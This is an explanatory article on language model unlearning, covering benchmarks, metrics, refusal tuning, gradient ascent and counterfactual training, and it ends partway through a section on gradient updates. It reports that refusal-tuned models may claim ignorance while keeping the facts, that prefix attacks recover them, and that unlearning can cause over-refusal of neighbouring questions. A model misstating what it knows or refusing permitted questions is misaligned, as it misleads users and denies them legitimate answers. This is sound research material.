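# Unlearning strength, preservation of other knowledge and access to training data in language model unlearning

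## What is language model unlearning, and what data does it use?

Language model unlearning means changing a trained language model so that it no longer holds or uses chosen knowledge, while keeping its other knowledge and abilities intact. Requests for it come from people who invoke the European "right to be forgotten", from publishers whose books a model can reproduce, and from developers who do not want a model to help anyone build a weapon. The most direct method is to remove the relevant text from the training data and train again, but this is far too expensive for large models, and outside auditors usually cannot access the data, as Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models*. Their survey covers more than 180 papers published since 2021, most of which are about finding a cheaper change to the trained model that has nearly the same effect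 as retraining.

*TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark of unlearning methods that uses 200 fictional authors invented by the language model GPT-4. One is a novelist named Carmen Montenegro. A model that has learned about Montenegro can answer the question "What genre of books does Carmen Montenegro predominantly write in?" The data set gives the correct answer as "Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes in the genre of Historical Fiction." If someone asks for Montenegro's removal, the model should lose this answer and every other fact about Montenegro's life and books. It should still answer questions about the other 199 authors, real novelists, and everything else.

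### How the model learned the fact

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for every possible next token from the text so far. To generate text, it picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the computation. In "greedy decoding", it always picks the most likely token. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts.

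The loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to that token. If the text "writes in the genre of" is followed by "Historical" and the model gave "Historical" a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.1. At a probability of 0.01, it is about 4.6. Training repeatedly shifts the weights in the direction that lowers the average loss. That direction comes from the gradient, the slope of the loss with respect to each weight.

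Pretraining does this on trillions of tokens, mostly from the web. Fine-tuning continues the same process on a smaller, chosen set of texts. Maini and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta with about seven billion weights, on their 4,000 questions and answers about invented authors. After five passes over the data, the model's score on a measure of word overlap with the correct answers had risen from 0.36 to 0.98.

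### Forget set, retain set and the standard objective

The original training corpus is all the text the model learned from, including any fine-tuning data used to teach it the target. In the example, this is the web text used to train Llama-2 plus the 4,000 question-answer pairs. The forget set contains the examples that specify what an unlearning method should remove, which here are the twenty pairs about Montenegro. The retain set contains the examples used to preserve the rest of the model's behaviour, such as pairs about the other authors.

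Qiu and colleagues' formal definition divides the whole training corpus into a forget set and a retain set. In practice, the retain set is a small sample, because nobody runs an unlearning method over trillions of tokens. If the corpus is unavailable, both sets have to come from other sources.

The standard of success is the retrained reference, a model trained from the start without the target data. A model trained without data about Montenegro would still guess some answers about it correctly, so an unlearned model should match the reference's score rather than score zero. Building the reference takes little compute when the target is an invented author, because researchers can take the same pretrained model and repeat only the fine-tuning, leaving out the forget set. If the model learned the target in pretraining, they would have to repeat the pretraining. Qiu and colleagues therefore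 use a simpler goal for large models, which is that the model should no longer memorise the forget set and should keep all other content.

Most methods that change the weights minimise some version of one formula:

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{forget}}(\theta) + \lambda\, L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights and $\lambda$ for the importance of retention relative to removal. The retain loss is usually the ordinary training loss, averaged over the retain set, but some methods instead use the distance between the new model's predictions and the old model's. The forget loss varies more. The simplest version is the ordinary loss on the forget set with a minus sign in front. *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2024) treats this version as the foundational baseline. Minimising the whole then raises the loss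 on Montenegro's answers, a procedure known as gradient ascent, while it keeps the loss on other answers low. In refusal tuning, the forget loss is the ordinary loss on a substitute answer such as "I don't know".

The two terms conflict even in this small example. Only two of the ten words in the answer about Montenegro state the fact. The other eight are a name already in the question and a phrase, "predominantly writes in the genre of", that could apply to any novelist. Plain gradient ascent lowers the probability of all ten words, while the retain loss raises the probability of the phrase wherever it appears in an answer about another author. Yüce, Nikolaou and Flammarion (2026) build a method on this distinction in *Learning What to Forget*. They separate "forget-specific" tokens from "structural" ones, which a model would produce whether or not it had seen the forget set. They identify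 forget-specific tokens as those the model can lose with little increase in the retain loss.

### Three demands

People who ask for knowledge of Montenegro to be removed want strong unlearning. Unlearning strength is how hard it is to recover the knowledge by rephrasing questions, supplying the start of an answer, training the model a little further or altering its weights. The model's operator also wants non-target preservation, which means keeping the model's general ability and its neighbour knowledge. Neighbour knowledge consists of facts close to the target that should survive, such as those about a colleague of the person removed. A more recent requirement is that the method work without the data from which the model learned the target. That data may be secret or under licence, and using private records to delete them from the model exposes them again.

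Tan, Li and colleagues (2026) write in *Less is More* that most existing unlearning methods need the original training corpus, and work either by gradient updates that affect much of the model or by training it to refuse. They say this creates "a tension among unlearning strength, non-target preservation, and data availability". They propose Geometric Unlearning, which acts on the model's internal activations instead of its answers.

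The formula above makes the claim plausible. However much data there is, strength and preservation compete through $\lambda$. Both terms are averages over examples, so unlearning also requires data. A small forget set covers only part of what should be removed, and a small or unrepresentative retain set leaves more of the model unprotected. This doesn't prove that the conflict is unavoidable or that it affects every method equally. Those questions require experiments, which depend heavily on how the model acquired the target knowledge.

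### Where the target knowledge comes from

Researchers mainly use four test beds for unlearning. In two of them, they first fine-tune the model on the information it will later be made to unlearn. The other two test the unlearning of information that ordinary models already learned in pretraining.

| Test bed | Target | Source of the knowledge | Forget examples supplied | Retain examples supplied |
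|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU | Fictional authors | Fine-tuning | The exact question-answer pairs | Pairs about the remaining authors |
| MUSE | BBC news articles; the Harry Potter books | Fine-tuning | The exact texts | Other BBC articles; a Harry Potter fan wiki |
| RWKU | 200 famous people | Pretraining | None, only the target's name and a short description | None |
| WMDP | Hazardous knowledge | Pretraining | Research papers and code documents on the subject | General Wikipedia text |

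Montenegro is one of 200 invented authors in the TOFU benchmark, each with 20 question-answer pairs. Researchers can remove 1, 5 or 10% of the data, which is 2, 10 or 20 authors, or 40, 200 or 400 pairs (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026, *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*). Maini and colleagues tried to keep the authors free of anything a model might already have read. In a first draft, GPT-4 gave most of them birth years in the 1970s and filled their book titles with "echoes", "shadows" and "whispers", so the team fixed each author's birthplace, birth year, genre and parents' occupations in advance. To test whether a model keeps its other knowledge, they added questions that are progressively less related to the removed data, first on the other invented authors, then on real authors and then on general facts about the world. They concede that the benchmark skips a hard part of the real problem,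 since it includes exact forget and retain sets that a company with a deletion request would first have to find.

Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *MUSE*, used longer, real texts. Their news set consists of BBC articles from after August 2023, which they taught to Llama-2, a model Meta had released before then. For the Harry Potter books, they chose a base model whose pretraining data did not include them. For each set, they fine-tuned one copy of the base model on the forget and retain texts and another on the retain texts alone, with the second serving as the retrained reference. They judged unlearning methods on six criteria, three for data owners and three for companies running the models. A data owner would want the model not to recite the text or answer questions about it, and would want nobody to be able to detect that the text was once in the training data. A company would want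 the model to keep its other knowledge, and would want the method to work for large removals and for requests that arrive one after another.

In *RWKU*, Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) test the unlearning of what models have already learned about famous people, such as Stephen King. From a list of famous names, they chose the 200 people whose Wikipedia pages had the most views. They had GPT-4 write questions from those pages and kept the ones that LLaMA3 8B could answer. The benchmark has 13,131 probes of this target knowledge, more than half of them adversarial, meaning they are worded to trick the model into answering. Another 11,379 probes test neighbour knowledge, which comes from pages that each person's page links to. *RWKU* provides no training text for unlearning methods to use.

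WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, concerns a field of knowledge rather than a person. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) collected 4,157 multiple-choice questions from experts in biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry; *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) gives the number as 3,668. The questions cover knowledge that leads to or is closely related to dangerous knowledge, because publishing the dangerous facts themselves would be a hazard. Each question has four options, so a model that has lost the knowledge should score near 25%, while its scores on general tests should not change. According to Jin and colleagues, the forget examples are papers from the medical archive PubMed and documents from the code site GitHub. These cover the right subjects but are not a record of any particular model's training data.

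Whether researchers have the "original data" depends on where the model learned the target knowledge. For TOFU and MUSE, they have all the text from which the model learned it. A method can therefore avoid the pretraining corpus but still train on the question-answer pairs that taught the model about Montenegro, so a claim to work "without the original training data" means little on these benchmarks unless we know whether the method used such text. RWKU and WMDP are closest to a real deletion request, but success on them is also hardest to verify, because nobody has the original passages or a retrained reference model, which rules out some of the most informative measures.

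### How researchers measure removal and preservation

ROUGE scores the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one. TOFU and RWKU use ROUGE-L recall, which finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both answers in the same order, possibly with other words in between, and divides its length by the length of the correct answer. The measure is easy to compute, but a wrong answer can score highly if it shares most of its wording with the correct one. For example, if the unlearned model gave Montenegro's full name followed by "predominantly writes in the genre of Romance", it would match eight of the correct answer's ten words and score 0.8, even though the genre is wrong. Unlearning also shouldn't aim for a score of zero, because even a model that never saw the data will match some words. On questions about the BBC articles to be forgotten, Lee and colleagues measured 33.1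 out of 100 for a reference model that had never seen them.

Exact memorization is the share of positions at which the model's likeliest next token is the correct one, given the question and the true answer up to that point:

$$\text{EM} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbf{1}\{\hat{y}_t = y_t\}$$

$T$ is the number of tokens in the answer, $y_t$ the correct token at position $t$ and $\hat{y}_t$ the model's choice.

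Extraction strength depends on how much of the answer one has to give away before the model finishes it. Let $k$ be the smallest number of opening tokens after which greedy decoding reproduces the whole remainder exactly. Then, in the compact form that appears in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026),

$$\text{ES} = 1 - \frac{k}{T}$$

Papers differ by one token in how they count $k$. In the Montenegro example, the answer has ten words, each treated here as one token. Before unlearning, the model gives the full answer from the question alone, so $k = 0$ and ES is 1. After refusal tuning, the model might reply "I don't know" to the question but still complete the other eight words once the answer begins with "Carmen Montenegro". Then $k = 2$ and ES is $1 - 2/10 = 0.8$, although ROUGE on the plain question is zero.

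Low extraction strength (ES) values need more careful interpretation. Suppose a model needs the first eight words of a ten-word answer before it supplies "Historical Fiction". Its ES is only 0.2, yet it has produced the genre by itself, because those eight words give no hint of it. A model that never learned the genre might guess "Romance" after the eighth word but still complete "Historical" with "Fiction", which gives it an ES of 0.1 and an exact memorization of 0.9. On a single answer with the fact at the end, ES therefore barely distinguishes a model that knows the fact from one that doesn't, and exact memorization mostly rewards getting the surrounding words right. Averaging over many questions helps, as does comparing with the retrained reference where one exists.

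Forget quality builds that comparison in. It starts from the truth ratio, which sets wrong answers against the right one:

$$R = \frac{\text{average of } P(\text{wrong answer}\mid q)^{1/\text{length}}}{P(\text{paraphrased correct answer}\mid q)^{1/\text{length}}}$$

The exponent corrects for the length of each answer, $q$ is the question, and the average runs over five wrong answers in the same style ("Carmen Montenegro's primary literary genre is Romance"). The correct answer is paraphrased because fine-tuning inflates the probability of the exact wording. $R$ is small for a model that has learned the fact, because the model gives the wrong answers little probability, and moves towards 1 for a model that hasn't. Maini and colleagues compute $R$ on every forget question for both the unlearned model and the retrained reference, then apply a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest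 gap between the two cumulative distributions. Forget quality is the p-value of that test. A high value means that the test found no clear difference between the models, and the customary threshold is 0.05. Since p-values shrink as samples grow, the same gap between the models yields a lower forget quality on the 400 questions of the 10% split than on the 40 of the 1% split, so scores on different splits are not comparable. Dorna and colleagues also report their own truth ratio, the correct answer's share of the combined probability, which, unlike $R$, is high when the model knows the fact.

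TOFU measures how well a model preserves other knowledge with a score called model utility. The score is the harmonic mean of nine numbers: answer probability, ROUGE and a rescaled truth ratio on each of the three sets of questions outside the target. A single low number reduces the harmonic mean more than it reduces the ordinary average. With eight numbers at 0.9 and one at 0.1, the ordinary average is 0.81 and the harmonic mean is 0.48.

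PrivLeak, from MUSE, concerns whether an outsider could detect that the forget set was once in the training data. A membership inference test guesses this from the probabilities the model gives to a text. Lee and colleagues run such a test on the forget texts and on fresh texts of the same kind, and summarise its success as an AUC, the chance that it ranks a random text from one group above a random text from the other. An AUC of 0.5 is a coin toss. They then compare the unlearned model with the reference:

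$$\text{PrivLeak} = \frac{\text{AUC}_{\text{unlearned}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{retrained}}}{\text{AUC}_{\text{retrained}}} \times 100$$

The ideal value is zero. In their convention, a negative value means that the forget texts still look familiar to the model. A positive value means that they look stranger than text it has never seen, which also reveals tampering. The reference's AUC on the news set was 0.47, so the scale there runs from −100 to about +113, and the model before unlearning scored −99.8. *GROM* (2026), which introduces a method without gradient training, reports −3.80 on the same set, compared with values above 100 for two older methods. *EvoMU* (2026) cautions that the underlying membership test can vary a good deal from one random sample of texts to another, so small differences deserve little weight.

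Two studies have tested the measures themselves. Dorna and colleagues trained 30 models with a set of TOFU facts and 30 without them, then checked how well each measure separated the two sets of models, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The truth ratio scored 0.95, extraction strength 0.92, exact memorization 0.90 and ROUGE 0.79. They also checked whether a model judged to have forgotten the facts was still judged that way after its weights were compressed to four bits each and after a round of retraining on the forget set. Extraction strength had the highest combined score, 0.85. Membership tests separated the two sets of models about as well but ranked near the bottom overall, because compression alone often reversed their results. Wang and colleagues had already chosen extraction strength for a different reason: its scores before an attack on the model best predicted its scores afterwards.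 Both studies used fictional authors whom the models had learned about through fine-tuning, so the ranking is well supported for knowledge learned that way but untested for knowledge absorbed from thousands of scattered pages in pretraining.

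## Why does teaching a model to refuse leave the knowledge in place?

Refusal tuning trains a model to answer "I don't know" to questions about the target. It is fast, taking about two minutes per target in *On the Hidden Costs of Counterfactual Knowledge Training in LLM Unlearning* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026), compared with eight for gradient ascent. It also needs little data, because the basic version uses only questions about the target and none of the text the model learned the answers from. But because of the loss it uses, refusal tuning mostly changes how a reply begins.

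### What the loss constrains

Let $q$ be a question about the target and $r$ a refusal made up of tokens $r_1, r_2$ and so on. The refusal-tuning loss is

$$L_{\text{refuse}}(\theta) = -\log p_\theta(r\mid q) = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(r_t \mid q, r_{<t})$$

where $r_{<t}$ stands for the refusal tokens before position $t$. Every term is the probability of a refusal token after the question and the earlier part of the refusal. The true answer doesn't appear anywhere.

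Suppose that before unlearning, the model answers the question about Carmen Montenegro's genre with "She writes historical fiction." This is five tokens, counting the full stop. Suppose also that the model assigns each token a probability of 0.95 given the tokens before it, so the whole answer has a probability of $0.95^5$, or about 0.77. Refusal tuning raises the probability that the reply starts with "I", as in "I don't know". Because the probabilities of the possible first tokens add up to one, the probability of "She" has to fall, say to 0.01. If the other four probabilities stay at 0.95, the whole answer now has a probability of $0.01 \times 0.95^4$, or about 0.008, and almost never appears in reply to the plain question.

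The other four probabilities don't have to change. If someone starts the reply with "She", the model completes the sentence with a probability of $0.95^4$, about 0.81, even though "She" gives no hint of the genre. Extraction strength falls only from 1 to 0.8, because the first of the five tokens is still enough to produce the rest. Training on refusals can shift the later probabilities indirectly, since the same weights produce all of them, but the loss doesn't reward such a shift.

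Another version trains the model to rank a refusal above the true answer $a$. It adapts direct preference optimisation, a method that trains models on pairs of better and worse responses:

$$L_{\text{pref}}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{p_\theta(r\mid q)}{p_0(r\mid q)} - \beta \log\frac{p_\theta(a\mid q)}{p_0(a\mid q)}\right)$$

Here $p_0$ is the original model, $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta$ is a constant. The loss falls as training makes the refusal more likely and the answer less likely than they were under the original model. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) draws the preferred response from a pool of 100 refusals so that the model doesn't learn just one phrase.

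This version does involve the later answer tokens, because $p_\theta(a\mid q)$ is the product of all five probabilities, but the loss depends only on that product. The product falls from 0.77 to 0.008 whether "She" drops to 0.01 or all five tokens drop to about 0.38. In the second case, someone who supplied "She" would get the rest of the answer only about 2% of the time. Training favours the first outcome for two reasons. First, the refusal and the answer compete directly only at the first token. Second, the gradient on a token's logit, the raw score that the model converts into a probability, is proportional to one minus that probability, so it is about twenty times as strong for a token already at 0.01 as for one still at 0.95.

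### Evidence that the answers remain

Chen, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test so far in *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning*, using models that process both images and text. They taught the models about invented people, each with a face and a biography, and then had the models unlearn 5% of those people. Their method combines refusal training, a loss that lowers the probability of the answer words, and training that preserves other answers. Without the loss on the answer words, a model with eight billion weights still refused well in open conversation, scoring 4.1 out of 5. But on multiple-choice questions that gave it no way to refuse, it picked the right answer 50% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. With all three parts, it picked the right answer 16% of the time.

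A score below chance can help reveal the right answer, because an attacker could look for the option the model avoids. Chen and colleagues therefore tried always choosing the model's first, second, third or fourth preference. The best of these rules was right 30% of the time, which is indistinguishable from guessing. Their experiment is also evidence against a simple contrast between refusal and erasure. When they kept the loss on the answer words but dropped the refusal training, forced-choice accuracy was 58%, so lowering the probability of the answer words did no better by itself than refusal training did.

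In *Unlearners Can Lie*, Gu, Du and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in hazardous biology, a subject that models learn in pretraining. A model tuned to refuse often said "I don't know" to open questions from WMDP but kept a high accuracy on the multiple-choice versions. They call its refusals "shallow and deceptive". They also applied refusal tuning to a model after another method, RMU, had removed most of the knowledge by scrambling the model's internal activations. This model refused 63% of the questions the first time they were asked, but only 26% both times. Since it had little of this knowledge left, its inconsistent refusals have a different cause. Gu and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to respond to certain wordings with "I don't know", rather than to recognize in general when it lacked the answer.

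In *Model Collapse Is Not a Bug but a Feature in Machine Unlearning* (2026), Scholten, Xhonneux and colleagues report the experiment closest to the five-token example. They refusal-tuned models on the 10% split of TOFU and sampled 100 replies to each forget question. Even the most revealing replies contained little of the true answers. When they made the models continue from a short, neutral opening that contained no part of the answer, much of the information came back. This is a weaker intervention than supplying the answer's first tokens. On the same TOFU split, *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need For Unlearning* (2026) reports a forgetting score of 61 for refusal tuning alone and more than 80 when the same refusal training is combined with an erasure method.

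Chen and colleagues also cite earlier research showing that a model's refusal behaviour can change while its underlying knowledge stays the same.

The gap at the first token comes from the standard loss, and training on more starting points can partly close it. In *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) take a random number of tokens from the start of the true answer and train the model to switch to a refusal from there. In the Montenegro example, some training replies would already begin with "She writes" and have to continue with "I am unable to verify this information." They also train the model to prefer the refusal's first token at every position within the partial answer.

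Tests of the JensUn++ method covered four real topics that models learn about in pretraining, including the 1986 Challenger disaster and the Salem witch trials. A fact counted as forgotten only if none of many direct, reversed and indirect questions drew it out. For a Llama model with three billion weights, the share of facts the questions drew out fell from 95% before unlearning to 3% afterwards. Attempts to trick the model, including role-play and questions in other languages, did not raise that share. Refusal training can therefore be much harder to get around than the basic loss suggests. But these tests measure only what the model writes, so a model that refuses every prompt in them could still hold the facts in its weights.

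### Over-refusal

A model trained to refuse questions about a target may also wrongly refuse valid questions close to it. *Harmonizing Multi-Objective LLM Unlearning via Unified Domain Representation and Bidirectional Logit Distillation* (Zhong, Liu and Zhu, 2026) calls this over-refusal and gives the example of a model that has unlearned Harry Potter and then declines to discuss *Fantastic Beasts*. The refusal loss makes this likely because it includes only questions that call for a refusal, so the model can learn which questions it should still answer only from the retain set.

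When Chen and colleagues removed the training on retained answers, their model refused 100% of the retained questions. *Which Concepts to Forget and How to Refuse?* (2026) describes a milder form of this over-refusal in vision-language models that unlearn one concept after another. These models refuse inputs that only partly resemble a forgotten concept, because the refusal component was not trained on cases where it should stay inactive.

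When training includes a retain set, over-refusal can be fairly rare, though the rate varies by topic. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) introduces JensUn, the predecessor of JensUn++, which trains models towards the reply "No idea". In the evaluation, an unlearned model was asked 400 questions about neighbouring topics, each in ten wordings. Refusals and broken fragments of refusals made up 4.2% of the 4,000 replies. The rate was 0.5% for questions about space missions and 9.0% for questions close to the Cod Wars, the fishing disputes between Britain and Iceland. All 400 questions came from the retain set used in training, so the rate could well be higher for neighbouring questions outside it.

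Peleg and colleagues found that how well a model keeps related knowledge depends heavily on which questions the retain set contains. For the Challenger disaster, the most closely related questions are about other facts concerning the same space shuttle, such as the year of its first flight. The original model answered 44% of these correctly. After JensUn++ training with a retain set that covered similar topics but not the shuttle itself, it answered none correctly. The method did much better when the training data included questions of this kind. Across three models that unlearned all four topics in turn, average accuracy on the most closely related questions fell by between 3 and 9 percentage points.

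Training a model to resist tricks can also make it refuse too much. Zhong and colleagues fine-tuned a model to refuse questions about Harry Potter, including ones where an attacker had already begun the reply, and to answer retained and neighbouring questions correctly. The success rate of such attacks fell from 70.5% to 1.5%, but the score on general questions also fell from 84.3 to 49.6, and accuracy on neighbouring topics from 57.3% to 50.7%. They attribute these drops to "catastrophic over-refusal", but the model seems to have lost some ability as well, because its accuracy also fell from 60.8% to 50.2% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam whose standard questions have no option to refuse. Their own method, which trains the model to match the raw scores of a suitably instructed copy, kept the general score at 78.1 and neighbour accuracy at 58.5%, but attacks succeeded 12.5% of the time.

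### Would a false answer work better?

Counterfactual tuning replaces the true answer with an invented one. The loss has the same form as in refusal tuning, $-\log p_\theta(\tilde{a}\mid q)$, where $\tilde{a}$ is a false answer such as "She writes romance." Some versions train on whole passages of false biography instead. The method is appealing because the model still answers questions, so it doesn't learn a habit of refusing that could spread to other questions.

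Ye and colleagues compared this approach with refusal and with suppression, which only lowers the probability of the target text. They used the famous people in RWKU and ran seven methods on two models, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. Their main measure, retain cost, divides the loss of accuracy on neighbour knowledge by the loss of accuracy on the target:

$$C_r = \frac{\Delta_r}{\Delta_f}$$

A ratio of 0.5 means the model lost one point of neighbour accuracy for every two points of target accuracy it lost. They also used HaluEval, which tests for hallucination on unrelated material. A higher score means fewer hallucinations.

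| Approach | Method | Target accuracy, Llama | Retain cost, Llama / Mistral | HaluEval score, Llama / Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original model | 0.923 | – | 0.708 / 0.819 |
| Suppression | Gradient ascent | 0.468 | 0.28 / 0.45 | 0.657 / 0.772 |
| Suppression | Negative preference optimisation | 0.351 | 0.33 / 0.51 | 0.662 / 0.795 |
| Refusal | Refusal loss | 0.517 | 0.44 / 0.50 | 0.851 / 0.764 |
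| Refusal | Refusal ranked above the model's own answer | 0.452 | 0.54 / 0.58 | 0.918 / 0.715 |
| Counterfactual | Training on false passages | 0.624 | 1.30 / 1.60 | 0.382 / 0.706 |
| Counterfactual | False passage ranked above the model's own answer | 0.368 | 0.92 / 0.91 | 0.449 / 0.335 |
| Counterfactual | Alternative answers to questions (AltPO) | 0.281 | 0.61 / 0.71 | 0.454 / 0.566 |

Training on false passages did the most damage, removing more neighbour knowledge than target knowledge. Refusal did more damage than suppression on Llama, but the two were close on Mistral. The refusal methods damaged neighbour knowledge mostly in question-and-answer form rather than in fill-in-the-blank sentences, which suggests that the models were refusing questions whose answers they still had. The accuracies published for the preference version of refusal on Llama imply a damage figure of 0.49, not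 0.54.

The three approaches overlap more than their averages suggest. AltPO had the lowest target accuracy on Llama, and its loss of other knowledge was only slightly greater than that of the preference version of refusal. The results also cover only one level of forgetting for each method, and the loss could change if researchers made a method forget more or less.

Ye and colleagues offer two explanations for the poor results of counterfactual tuning. The first is that the false texts contradict each other. One passage might give Stephen King's birthplace as Beijing and another as Tokyo, so training on one undoes training on the other. The gradients conflicted for nearly half of all pairs of false passages, compared with fewer than 10% of pairs of true ones. The researchers then had a language model invent one consistent false profile per person and write 500 passages from it. This almost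 eliminated the conflicts and lowered target accuracy from 0.49 to 0.38, but neighbour accuracy stayed at 0.57, far below the original 0.92. Contradictions therefore explain part of the weak forgetting, but not the damage to neighbour knowledge.

The second explanation is that a model trained to state falsehoods about one person becomes more likely to invent things in general. All three counterfactual methods lowered the HaluEval score on both models, by 25 to 33 points on Llama. The refusal methods seemed to improve Llama, but Ye and colleagues think the test's scoring happened to favor its tendency to refuse. On Mistral, the preference version of refusal training lowered the score by 10 points, almost as much as training on false passages did.

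### The case for refusing

Unlearned models that aren't trained to refuse can invent answers, and this has to be weighed against the remaining weaknesses of refusal. When Gu and colleagues asked an RMU-unlearned model about Vioxx, a painkiller withdrawn because of its risks to the heart, it made up a description of the drug. They consider such fabrications more misleading than an open statement of uncertainty because a user can't tell them from real answers. Peleg and colleagues found that models trained only to suppress facts about a famous singer's legal guardianship answered a question about the singer with invented sexual scandals or gibberish. A person who asks a company to delete private facts could therefore end up with a model that spreads false claims about them.

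Ye and colleagues also argue, on practical grounds, that over-refusal is a fairly limited problem that further training on unrelated questions can partly correct, whereas developers spend heavily on even small improvements in truthfulness.

*TULIP* (2026) argues the opposite, that an unlearned model should give a plausible wrong answer by the standard of the retrained reference. *ASRU* (2026) starts from the same standard but concludes that the model should say plainly that it cannot provide the information. They disagree because the standard doesn't settle how the model should respond. A TOFU reference model has trained on thousands of confident answers about authors, so it guesses when asked about an unknown one. A general assistant trained well to admit ignorance might instead say that it has never heard of the person.

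The honesty of a refusal also depends on its wording and on whether the model still holds the facts. A model that still holds them can truthfully say "I can't provide information about that person" but not "I don't know". Chen and colleagues use the term "honest ignorance" for cases where the model says it doesn't know and the facts are gone. They require that the model no longer favour the right answer in a forced choice, that it admit it lacks the information, and that it answer everything else as before.

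### Combining erasure with refusal

In *Distinguishable Deletion*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) try to remove the knowledge first and then use the trace of its removal to decide when to refuse. They measure how strongly a model favours any continuation at all by a quantity called free energy. With $z_v$ as the model's logit for token $v$, and leaving out a temperature constant, it is

$$E = -\log \sum_{v} e^{z_v}$$

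Low energy is meant to indicate that the model has an answer ready, and high energy that it doesn't. For example, in a toy vocabulary of three tokens, logits of 10, 0 and 0 give an energy of about −10, and the model assigns almost all the probability to the first token. Logits of 0, 0 and 0 give an energy of about −1.1, and the model assigns each token the same probability.

Training combines the ordinary loss on the retain set with penalties on energy:

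$$L = L_{\text{retain}} + \lambda\left[\sum_{\text{forget}} \max(m_u - E,\,0)^2 + \sum_{\text{retain}} \max(E - m_r,\,0)^2\right]$$

The first sum pushes the energy of forget answers above a margin $m_u$, and the second keeps the energy of retained answers below a margin $m_r$. Both margins are energies computed from the original model, $m_r$ from the higher-scoring half of its vocabulary and $m_u$ from the lower-scoring half. Unlike refusal tuning, the loss covers every position in the true answer, so it also acts on the tokens after "She". After training, a separate check averages the energy of the highest-energy tokens in each reply. If the average is above a threshold midway between the typical margins, the system replaces the reply with a refusal.

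On the 10% split of TOFU with a Llama model of eight billion parameters, an erasure score that includes extraction strength rose from 0.07 to 9.55, while the score for retained knowledge barely changed, from 7.46 to 7.43. The best of seven other methods reached an erasure score of 7.34. The check detected all the forget questions, even after attempts to disguise them, while one method that relies on instructions in the prompt fell from 78% to 31%. On WMDP, accuracy in hazardous biology dropped from 65% to 26%, close to chance, but MMLU accuracy also dropped, from 58.5% to 52.6%, which was the smallest loss among the methods compared.

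Energy is an imperfect sign of knowledge. Subtracting 9 from every logit in the first toy case gives 1, −9 and −9. This raises the energy to about −1.0, above that of the model with no preference, but leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the model is still almost certain. A model could in principle satisfy the penalty this way without losing any knowledge. The high erasure score on TOFU suggests that this did not happen there, since extraction strength depends on which tokens the model prefers, not on the overall level of its logits.

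The MUSE news results are harder to interpret, because a system that refuses will score near zero on questions about the forgotten articles whatever its weights contain. The score on these questions fell to 0.75 out of 100, far below the retrained reference's 33. The refusal check also runs outside the weights, so anyone who operates the model without it depends entirely on the erasure. The erasure requires the true answers to the forget questions and a retain set, so someone who has only a name to remove can't use the method.

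## Why do broad gradient updates damage what should be kept?

Gradient ascent lowers the probability of every word in the true answer, whereas refusal tuning leaves most of the answer alone. Gradient ascent can remove an answer completely, but it often ruins the rest of the model.

### A loss with no lower limit

For a question $q$ and its true answer $a$, gradient ascent minimises

$$L_{\text{GA}}(\theta) = \log p_\theta(a\mid q)$$

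The ordinary training loss is the negative log of the probability the model gives the answer. It can't fall below zero, which it reaches when that probability is 1. The reversed loss is the log probability itself, which has no lower limit. It is −4.6 when the probability is 0.01 and −13.8 when it is one in a million. Even when the model is already very unlikely to produce the answer, making the answer a thousand times less likely still lowers the loss.

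Gradient ascent also doesn't slow down as the model forgets a fact. The push on a token's logit is proportional to one minus the token's probability, so ordinary training slows as the model learns the token, while gradient ascent pushes hardest once the fact is gone. In *Negative Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) blame this for what they call "catastrophic collapse", and prove that in a simple logistic classifier, gradient ascent moves the weights away from their starting point in proportion to the number of steps.

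When Zhang and colleagues ran gradient ascent on the 5% split of TOFU, model utility quickly dropped to zero. Forget quality rose briefly and then fell too. The fall makes sense because forget quality measures similarity to the retrained reference, which still writes fluent sentences about authors it wasn't trained on. On the 1% split, forget quality peaked after only six steps. Stopping at the peak would limit the damage, but the researchers found no pattern that predicted when it would come.

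*LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a collapsed model that, when asked about the professions of a fictional author's parents, a mechanic and a florist, repeated the word "always" over and over. Its ROUGE score was zero, which looks like perfect removal.

### How one step changes other knowledge

Let $\ell_F$ be the ordinary loss on the forget set and $\ell_D$ the ordinary loss on some other data $D$, with gradients $g_F$ and $g_D$. One step of gradient ascent with learning rate $\eta$ moves the weights from $\theta$ to $\theta + \eta g_F$. If the step is small, the loss on $D$ changes by roughly its slope times the distance moved:

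$$\ell_D(\theta + \eta g_F) - \ell_D(\theta) \approx \eta\, g_D \cdot g_F$$

The inner product $g_D \cdot g_F$ multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the results. When $D$ is the forget set itself, the product is a sum of squares, so the loss rises, as intended. For any other data, a positive inner product means damage, zero means no effect, and a negative one means the model gets slightly better at $D$.

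Suppose a model has three weights, and the gradient is $(2, 3, 0)$ for the forget loss and $(2, 0, 1)$ for the retained loss. Both losses depend on the first weight, but only the forget loss depends on the second. With a learning rate of 0.01, one step raises the forget loss by $0.01 \times (4 + 9) = 0.13$ and the retained loss by $0.01 \times 4 = 0.04$. If the step changed only the second weight, the forget loss would still rise by 0.09 and the retained loss wouldn't change.

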